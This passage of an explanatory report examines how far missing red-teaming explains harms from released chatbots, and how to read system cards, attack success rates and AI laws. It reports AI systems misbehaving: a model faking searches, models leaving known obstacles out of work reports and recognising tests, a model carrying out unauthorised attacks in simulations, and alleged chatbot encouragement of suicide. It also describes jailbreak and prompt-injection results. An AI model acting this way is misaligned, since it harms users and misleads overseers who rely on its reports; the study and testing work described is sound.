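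OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its November 2025 court response, it argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the suit, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o can't have played a part, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died.

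Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June, and that the company also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

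These alleged harms took far longer to become public than Grok's. They happened in private, over many messages, and the Raine suit came 15 months after GPT-4o's release. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How typical these cases are

Journalists, regulators and researchers paid attention to these releases because something went wrong or because the developer was already famous. These cases therefore can't show how often lightly tested models cause harm, because harmless releases are less likely to be reported.

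Z.ai published no tests of the safeguards on its model GLM-5.2, yet the model resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals, and no serious harm from it seems to have become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model had been out for less than six months by early December 2026, and someone who misuses a downloaded copy leaves no record with Z.ai. The company may also have tested the model thoroughly in private.

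| Release | Testing on record | What happened or came to light | How soon and how easily | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Dangerous-capability tests, without published results at launch | Instructions for weapons, drugs and suicide | Within two days, with plain requests | Filters and new instructions, and a model card after six weeks |
| Grok's image editing (December 2025) | Refusal tests of the chat model | Millions of sexualised images, many of real people | Within days, by ordinary users | Paid access, then limits on editing real people |
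| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Safety tests, published eight months later | Harmful answers to almost any jailbroken request | Within two weeks, with an automated attack | A revised version, R1-0528, still answered 94% under a common jailbreak |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | No known red-teaming | A jailbreak for the previous model still worked | About 15 minutes of effort | A risk policy for future models |
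| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Two months of outside red-teaming, and about a week of tests for catastrophic risks | Alleged encouragement of suicide and delusions | Over a year, in long private conversations | Parental controls, then withdrawal from ChatGPT |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | No published safeguard results | Help with writing attack code, but no publicly known serious harm | Three weeks, in government tests | More safeguards for GLM-5.3 |

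## How much of the harm missing tests explain

Grok posted millions of sexualised images after a release with little published testing, but more testing might not have prevented them. Nobody can directly observe whether the same model, built by the same people, would have done less harm with more red-teaming, because a company releases each model only once.

Extra red-teaming prevents harm only if the testers find the flaw, the developer repairs it before release, and the repair works on the requests people actually send. Multiplying the rates for these three steps gives a rough estimate of how much harm it prevents. Suppose the testers have a 90% chance of finding a flaw, the developer repairs half of what they find, and a repair prevents 80% of the harm. Extra red-teaming would prevent 36% of the harm on average. Finding every flaw would raise this only to 40%, while repairing every flaw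 the testers found would raise it to 72%.

### Why comparing companies doesn't settle it

The effect of testing is hard to measure by comparing companies that test a lot with companies that test little, because those that test more usually also spend more on safety training, filters and monitoring. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, attributes the GPT models' resistance to jailbreaks to training on human feedback, training to refuse, large-scale red-teaming and repeated rounds of feedback. OpenAI did all of these, so the comparison can't show how much the red-teaming contributed.

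Popular models also attract more reports. Suppose two models each produce a harmful output once in 100,000 requests. If one receives 10 million requests a day and the other 10,000, the popular one will produce 100 harmful outputs a day and the other one every ten days. Journalists will hear far more about the popular model, even if its developer tested it more thoroughly.

Developers also tend to test most heavily where they expect danger. OpenAI, for example, reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of products. A simple comparison could therefore find that the most heavily tested models cause the most harm, even if testing made them safer.

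### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence, because researchers start with the same model and change one thing. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with story-writing models is the clearest example. In *ARES* (2026), a model trained on 4,000 examples aimed at weaknesses that an automated attacker had found became about as safe as one trained on 10,800 general safety examples. This suggests that training data based on a red team's findings can improve safety more per example than general safety data. But researchers usually run such experiments on small models and score them on benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about harm to users.

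Before-and-after measurements, such as Microsoft's 75% reduction for Phi-3, are weaker evidence because other things change at the same time. *AutoRed* (2025) further trained a Llama 3 model on automated attacks mixed with 7,000 ordinary instructions. Attack success fell by 25.2% on a set of attacks from another source, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks in the training data. The result doesn't show whether the same amount of some other safety training would have worked as well.

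In live products, harm rates also change for reasons unrelated to testing. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more within a single release than between releases. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A harm that becomes 30% rarer after a new round of red-teaming might have done so anyway. A very large drop is stronger evidence that the red-teaming helped, because the behaviours that varied most changed more between releases than within them.

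Comparisons between models rank third. They can reveal patterns worth testing in an experiment, but models from different companies differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of red-teaming.

A single incident is the weakest evidence. It proves that a model can cause a certain harm and that the developer's safeguards didn't stop it, but not how often the harm occurs. It can still provide some evidence about missing tests if outsiders know how the flaw was found.

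### Anthropic's comparison of 38,961 attacks

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compared several safety methods under attack. They paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold conversations with Anthropic's models and "make the AI behave badly", which produced 38,961 attacks. They assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking, so differences in the results should come from the models and not from the workers.

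There were four types of model, each in three sizes (2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters). The plain model was given one example conversation so that it would behave like a chatbot. The prompted model was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.

The other two types relied on a scoring model trained to recognise harmful answers. After each message, the red team's workers saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues trained the scoring model on the choices from attacks on the largest prompted model. In "rejection sampling", a prompted model wrote 16 answers and the system showed only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model itself to write answers that scored well.

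| Type of model | Use of the red team's choices | Harder to attack as it grew? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | No | The baseline |
| Prompted | None | No | Little different from the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | To pick the least harmful answers | No | The hardest to attack overall |
| Reinforcement learning | To train the model | Yes | As hard to attack as rejection sampling at the largest size |

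The workers attacked all of these models, but only those in which the researchers had used the red team's choices became harder to attack. The plain and prompted models did not. The experiment can't show that these choices were better than other safety data, because it didn't include a version whose scoring model was trained on something else.

The result for model size is less certain than it looks. The trend appears in the scoring model's ratings, and the researchers had trained the reinforcement-learning models to get good ratings from that same model. When the workers rated their own success, there was no clear trend with size, although the rejection-sampling models were still the hardest to attack. Raters also disagreed about what counted as success, with agreement of 0.32 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The rejection-sampling models often avoided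 harm by giving evasive answers, which would annoy ordinary users.

About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much more skilled than others. The main results held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's skill and for how harmful the intended attack was.

Later studies also give little reason to expect a model to be safer just because it is larger. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no relationship between size and attack success among small models. The larger ones were more vulnerable to two of the attacks that use meaningful text, perhaps because they understood the text better. The type of training made a clearer difference. Models trained only to imitate good answers were mostly 10–40% more robust than versions trained further on preferred and rejected answers.

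In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, but only 30.8% of the time against a Llama model less than half its size. Larger models tended to resist attacks better across the seven tested, but with so few models the trend could be due to chance. Davies attributes most of the recent progress in resisting attacks to companies' investment in defences, not to more capable models.

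The same 2026 study found that reminding a model to behave responsibly cut attack success from 50% to 10% on one model and from 45% to 5% on another. Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, found that their prompt made little difference. The results may differ because the later study used 20 fixed attacks per model, while Anthropic's workers could adapt to each answer. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had also made prompting look effective. A developer that relied on such tests could easily overestimate how safe its model was.

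### A test for single cases

When a released model causes harm, outsiders can judge how much missing tests contributed by checking whether people found the flaw soon after release and by ordinary means. If they did, a modest red team would probably have found it too. Outsiders then need to consider whether the developer would have fixed it.

"Soon" should mean after few attempts, because on the first day the users of a popular service can run into a flaw that a red team would almost certainly have missed. A flaw that one person finds by asking plainly, as the anonymous researcher did with Grok 4, is much stronger evidence that tests were missing.

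Grok's image editing clearly passes the first part of the test. Users needed only everyday requests to trigger the problem. In Reuters' first round of tests, even after X had tightened the rules, Grok complied so often that a tester who tried three times would have had a 99% chance of seeing it.

It is much less likely that xAI would have repaired it. The company had a warning four months earlier from The Verge's test of its video generator, yet X still launched the editing feature. In January, public anger and a formal investigation led to only a partial repair, and a private report from a red team would have put less pressure on the company. A warning before launch might have helped, because holding back a feature is easier than taking it away from users. Still, more testing alone would probably have prevented only a small part of this harm.

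A test designed to measure sycophancy would very likely have caught the problem with the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and some OpenAI testers had sensed that something was wrong. Users also noticed it quickly, but that alone is weak evidence that a test would have, because so many people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI would probably have acted on the result, too. It began withdrawing the update within days of releasing it, and a poor score on a sycophancy test would have been harder to dismiss than its testers' unease. The missing test therefore probably explains most of the harm the update did.

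When people find a failure quickly, the developer may also have left that area poorly defended on purpose. Davies describes models that look robust in the system card, but whose toxic text appears on social media soon after release. The company had concentrated its defences on a few subjects, such as biological misuse. More red-teaming would have revealed weaknesses that such a company already knew about.

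Hindsight is a bigger problem for this test, because almost any flaw looks easy to find once people know about it. A developer can get a more reliable answer by rerunning its checks on the old model. OpenAI did this for a flaw that first appeared in GPT-5.1, which faked searches by using its browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 continue conversations from before its release, and an automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before releasing the model. But discovery alone would not have ended it, since GPT-5.4 still did it.

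Researchers can also plant flaws and see whether testers find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours. Auditors' success varied greatly with the planting method. Behaviours that models learned from invented documents were easier to find than those they learned from demonstrations. A team's record on planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds natural ones.

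### The "security theater" critique

Some critics doubt that red-teaming, as companies practise it, prevents much harm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. They argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

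One complaint is that the goals are vague. Organisers often asked for any "harmful" behaviour, hoping testers would explore widely, but testers with little time kept returning to whatever worked. In the Anthropic experiment, one of the six exercises, some workers reused a template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter, because they earned more by finishing more tasks.

Broad goals also have advantages, according to a later experiment by a partly different team. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower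 one, and 17.3% when they named a specific example. The attacker evidently still found failures when given broad goals, although a success rate doesn't show how many different failures it found.

The experiment also supports the critics on one point, because the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model did. A developer that reports few failures may therefore have a safe model or may have asked its testers to look for other kinds of harm, and readers can't tell which unless the developer describes the instructions.

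The critics also found that companies rarely explained what they did with the results, so it was often hard to tell whether they had fixed the problems. None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The 2024 review suggests that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while external teams lack the power to block one. Outside researchers also had little influence. When a group told OpenAI about a trick that made ChatGPT reveal its training data, the company made changes only after the group published its findings 90 days later.

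Defenders of red-teaming can reply that releasing a model after a repair is often the right decision. Companies have also become more willing to act. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, and it took only days to repair the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither six exercises chosen from public reports nor a few good examples from one company can represent the whole industry, and Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do more in private.

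Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams pay too much attention to models and too little to how people use them. They want red-teaming to start before development, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the company retires the system. For the pharmacy chain, such a team might ask whether a pharmacist should check every answer about doses, a question that attacking the model would not raise.

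*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) gives an example from systems in which several AI agents work together. Whoever sets up the system makes a rule for who bears the consequences when something goes wrong. If the rule singles out one agent, capable agents may shift losses onto that agent. The operator could reduce this harm by changing the rule, without changing the models.

Developers now test finished products and replay real conversations, which partly answers this objection. Testers still need to attack the model itself, because a pharmacist who checks doses can't stop it from helping someone write malicious software. But this objection is still stronger than the other two, because few tests track how a chatbot affects people over months of use.

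*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red teams usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely compare it with what a motivated person could achieve using an ordinary web search. Some of the failures they count may therefore add little danger. If so, missing red-teaming explains less harm than the number of harmful outputs suggests.

Even critics of red-teaming agree that it finds problems, and they mainly object to treating it as proof of safety. In all six exercises, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

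### A study that would measure the effect

No published study seems to have assigned red-team budgets at random and then measured harm in use. A large developer could do it in five steps:

1. Train 20 release candidates from the same base model, using the same methods and data, so that they differ only by chance.
2. Choose ten at random to receive the company's usual red-team budget, and give the other ten five times as much.
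3. Have the same engineers repair what the testers find, with the same amount of time for each candidate.
4. Let every candidate answer the same large sample of recent user messages, and have graders who don't know the budgets count the harmful answers.
5. Publish the definition of harm and the planned analysis before the results come in.

The study would need several candidates per group, because a single candidate might be safer by luck. Suppose that candidates trained in the same way typically have harm rates within a factor of about 1.65 of their average. The study would then need about ten candidates per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the larger budget halves the harm rate. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 replies, each candidate would have to generate about 470,000 replies, or 9.4 million across the two groups. That is about seven times the number of conversations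 Williams and colleagues analysed. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 replies, the total would be about 940,000.

Replaying old messages protects users, because nobody receives the candidates' harmful answers. But replay leaves out attackers who adapt, so the developer should also pay outsiders to attack the candidates, assigning each outsider to a candidate at random, as Anthropic did. For a third group of candidates, the developer could spend the extra money on ordinary safety data instead of red-teaming. Without that group, the study couldn't show whether red-teaming is a better use of the money.

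The budgets could vary widely. Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. At the high end, OpenAI trained the automated attacker in *GPT-Red* with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) recruited more than 1,000 people for two experiments and randomly assigned them to different pay schemes. Everyone tried to make a small model produce harassing messages. Some earned a bonus based on harassment alone, and others earned more if the message also differed from earlier ones. Paying for novelty led people to explore new areas but made it harder for them to produce harassment. Researchers can therefore randomise the work of human red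 teams. But nobody repaired the model afterwards, so the experiments can't show any effect on users, and neither can the 2026 experiment with instructions.

According to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), developers and governments increasingly use randomised trials to measure how much an AI model improves people's performance. The main drawback of these trials is that they are slow. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out while it was running one biology trial, and it proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year instead of one for every release. A trial of red-team budgets could follow the same schedule. Its results would come too late for the models in the trial, but developers could use them to set budgets for later models.

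## Judging a developer's test report from outside

Until somebody runs such a trial, outsiders have to judge a model mostly by what its developer publishes. The pharmacy chain gets a system card, which might report an attack success rate of 2%, but it can't read the red team's notes. It has to use the card to decide whether to build a product on the model.

### What a system card should contain

| What to look for | What a reader can't conclude if it is missing |
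|---|---|
| The version tested, and which safeguards were on | That the results hold for the model on sale |
| The scope of the tests | That an unmentioned harm is rare, since perhaps nobody looked for it |
| Who the testers were | That anyone with the right knowledge tried |
| The hours they spent | That a clean result means more than a short search |
| Their access to the model | That they could have seen a weakness behind the filters |
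| The number of attempts, in total and per goal | How high the harm rate could still be |
| The scoring rule | What a "success" or a "violation" was |
| The failures found | Which risks remain, and which safeguards a deployer should add |
| Repairs and retests | That the released model is safer than the one that failed |

A card may not even cover the model a customer is buying. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for instance, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

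Readers also need to know which safeguards were on during testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and warns that the results do not reflect the models in public use. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%, but SecureBio left out the questions the model refused. The score therefore reflects the model's knowledge of virology, and a customer using the model with its usual filters would get less help.

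The computing time spent on a search for attacks shows that a developer took the search seriously, but not how varied the attacks were. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in A100 chips, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. Yet the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own tests before launch.

SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example for other testers. It gives the dates of access, the versions tested, the state of the filters, the failure and the retest. SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model. SecureBio also checked its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments.

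### Why attack success rates can seldom be compared

The pharmacy chain might want to choose between two models by their attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new drug and 40% survive three years on an old one, nobody can tell which drug is better, however many patients took part. Two attack success rates are comparable only if both are reasonably accurate estimates of the same kind of quantity.

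Many published comparisons fail the first condition. Researchers often use "attack success rate" to mean the share of goals they achieved, although the name suggests a share of attempts. A goal is one harmful request, such as help with a phishing website. Some researchers try each goal once, while others try it hundreds of times and count it as achieved if any attempt works.

One team reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of goals against a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new attack sampled 392 answers for each goal and kept the most promising one, while the established attack sampled only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

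Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeating a request would work without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% against the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but an elaborate jailbreak may add little to repeating the request.

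The requests can be a poor sample of what the developer wants to prevent. One of those 160 was for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any company forbids its model to give. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a worse score without being more dangerous.

Judges, the people or programs that score the answers, make mistakes too. Suppose a share α of the answers is truly harmful. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected attack success rate is

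TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge can make one of two equally safe models look more harmful, even if it is equally accurate on both. For example, two models might both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge might be right 80% of the time about each. If it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it will report that 46% of the answers are harmful. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, it will report 60%. This can happen in practice. Researchers have found that two common kinds of judge often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

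Comparing two models within one card is safer, because the developer usually tests both with the same prompts and the same judge. But the score itself may still mean little. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI says it removed the jailbreak examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, and that some of the remaining errors were the grader's. Removing easy examples makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate. If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the developer removes 800 that it passes, the rate rises from 2% to 10%.

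### How one model can score 2% or 40%

Suppose the pharmacy chain's model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time somebody attacks it, whatever the goal. An accurate judge flags exactly those answers. A lenient judge also flags 3% of harmless answers, perhaps because they mention an overdose while advising against it. The testers have 500 goals and count a goal as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds.

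| | Accurate judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | 2% (10 goals) | 5% (25 goals) |
| Ten attempts per goal | 18% (91 goals) | 40% (199 goals) |

If 2% of attempts succeed and the lenient judge also marks 3% of failures as successes, it marks 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.94%, of all attempts as successes. The chance that it marks at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9506¹⁰, or about 40%. With an accurate judge, the testers would need about 25 attempts per goal to reach 40%.

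All four numbers describe the same model, and a developer could truthfully report any of them. The pharmacy chain can't convert one into another without more information, because real goals differ in how often attempts succeed. If the 2% came from ten goals that always work and 490 that never do, the rate would still be 2% after a thousand attempts at each goal, assuming an accurate judge. A useful card would give the rate for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts, along with the judge's error rates for each model.

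### What different judges count as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on the scoring program to determine which answers were harmful.

To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues gave eight automatic judges the same 2,080 answers. The answers came from two small Llama models, each given the 520 requests in AdvBench under two different attacks. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand. The judges agreed on all but 112 of these, because the models had mostly refused. But those 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher considered harmful.

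| Who judged the answers to the weaker attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A reader could conclude that Llama 3 was the safer model from the HarmBench classifier's results, or the less safe one from those of OpenAI's tool. The researcher's labels showed no real difference between the models. HarmBench's classifier missed most of Llama 3's harmful answers, nearly all of them fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 harmless answers from Llama 3, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

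Some disagreements arose because judges used different standards, not because one of them had made a mistake. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Some judges flagged the story for violence, while others treated it as parody. The model had done what the request asked, but the story would mislead nobody. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while others count only answers that could plausibly cause harm.

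The success rate also depends on the cut-off. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

Even so, every judge gave the second attack, which disables a model's refusals from the inside, a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first. One person did the hand labeling and the models are old, so the exact error rates won't carry over to current systems. But a reader can reasonably trust a difference between success rates of 5% and 90%, and should probably ignore one between 2% and 5% unless several judges agree on it.

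### The Grok 4.20 card, line by line

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nine months later, the company's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described the successor model in eight pages, with the main misuse results in a small table. The model can run as a single agent or as several working together.

| Share of cases in which the model complied | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
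| Harmful requests in chat | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a user jailbreak | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The same, with a system jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful tasks for an agent, without a jailbreak | 0.30 | Not reported |
| Prompt injection | 0.33 | Not reported |

**Version.** xAI ran its own tests on the final version, but gave outside testers an early one. It doesn't describe what changed in between.

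The chat requests were in six languages, though the model supports several dozen more with varying skill. Grok 4.20 also accepts images and, on X, can generate them. xAI reports no safety results for either ability, even though regulators had begun investigating Grok's alteration of people's photographs three months earlier. This is probably the card's most serious omission.

xAI's outside testers looked mainly for catastrophic risks and deceptive behaviour. xAI doesn't name them or say how many there were, how long they had or what they found, so readers can conclude only that some outside testing took place.

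The chat test has "several thousand" requests. A rate of 0.00 is rounded and could be anything below 0.5%, so with 3,000 requests the model could have answered up to 14 of them. The jailbreaks were templates that fit in one message, so the result provides little evidence of how the model would handle attackers who adapt over a long conversation.

Another model judged whether Grok had helped, and xAI doesn't report how often those judgments were wrong. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law". As with Grok 4, the model may respond differently to a dangerous question that mentions no purpose.

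The fourth row comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether an agent will commit fraud, cybercrime or harassment when asked. Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of the tasks even though nobody had tried to trick it. xAI comments that the model "refuses most requests". xAI's card for Grok 4 reported 14% on harmful agent tasks, so the rate has roughly doubled. The new table leaves out Grok 4, although xAI includes it in the tables on honesty, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. Part of the increase could come from the set-up, since xAI tested Grok 4 with a refusal policy in its system prompt.

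Prompt injection, the method behind agent hijacking, worked a third of the time.

Two pages later, xAI reports a test in which an automated auditor invented scenarios that put pressure on the model. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of these chats, while someone who read only the first table would have expected a rate close to zero. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate was 32%, twice that of Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model having become better at following system prompts.

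**Repairs and retests.** xAI describes its safety training and a filter for chemical and biological questions, and plans to explore live monitoring of agents. It doesn't follow any failure through repair and retest, and it gives no limit for the 30% or the 33% figure. xAI published the card after releasing the model.

This card is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants a simple chatbot, but a company that wants an agent to read customers' email and make payments should not use Grok 4.20 without adding safeguards and running its own tests.

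### How the newest OpenAI and Anthropic cards compare

OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 card in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major card, summarises its main points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI disclosed that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse during development and that it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. It also reported that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but considers the problem only partly fixed.

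Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November card for version 5.2 includes a METR report on the model's capabilities and a section on prompt injection.

| | Grok 4.20 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
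| Version | Final version in-house, an early one for outsiders | Early and near-final versions for SecureBio | One model with two levels of safeguards |
| Outside testers | Not named | SecureBio and the UK institute, among others | METR, for 5.2 |
| Time for outsiders | Not stated | 18 days from access to SecureBio's final report | No public figure for 5.1 |
| A failure disclosed | 30% of harmful agent tasks completed | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks | More bad answers to single harmful requests, in 5.1 |
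| The response | More safeguards to be explored | Refusals adjusted | Safety instructions in the system prompt found to help |

OpenAI's disclosures are the most useful of the three to a deployer, partly because SecureBio published a separate account with dates. OpenAI also names its outside testers, which lets readers check one test against another. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score for staying within its authorised target, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulated cybersecurity evaluations that the UK's AISI ran before Astra's release, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed, but a reader who had only OpenAI's figure would have thought the problem was solved.

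The cards don't support a ranking of the three companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published in October, covers two cheaper models. 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives Sol's score on a test of indirect prompt injection as 97.13%. The remaining 2.87% isn't directly comparable with Grok's 33%, which is more than 11 times as high, because xAI used a public benchmark, while OpenAI used attacks from its own automated red team, which it also uses in training.

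The same report describes a better practice. OpenAI measured resistance to long jailbreak conversations at several levels of attacker effort, and both new models beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every level. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on one convenient choice of level.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer can also ask outsiders to check its argument instead of the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing unintended aims. Anthropic claims that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows of would do little harm, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the rest. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review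 by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

METR published its own review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

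METR agreed with Anthropic, but the most important point is that the conclusion depended on the model's limited capabilities, so it might not hold for the next model. Less than three weeks after the review, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a more capable one. If the conclusion had depended on the safeguards instead, it would have been more likely to hold for the new model too.

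METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as instructions for evading a monitor. But these omissions made the public version more reassuring than the full one, and only someone with access to both could have noticed.

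### What the law requires

The European Union is the only one of the three jurisdictions below that directly requires developers to red-team their models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Adversarial testing, with records | None directly, but large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | Similar to California's |
| Duty to publish results | Limited, since reports go mainly to the European Commission | A summary, no later than release | Similar to California's |
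| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European duty applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine developers for only four months.

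A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duty. Under the code, they should bring in independent external testers unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. It gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most tests, so a developer that allows less hasn't automatically broken the code. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission and need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

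California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The law sets no minimum number of testing hours or attempts, so a few sentences about unnamed testers, like xAI's, might well be enough to comply. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Both laws could still change, because an executive order of December 2025 directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

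Most of the harms a homework or pharmacy chatbot could do fall outside these rules. California's law, like OpenAI's policy on systemic risk, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A company that buys access to a model should therefore put its own requirements in the contract, and the nine items in the checklist are a reasonable start.

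### Legal protection for independent testers

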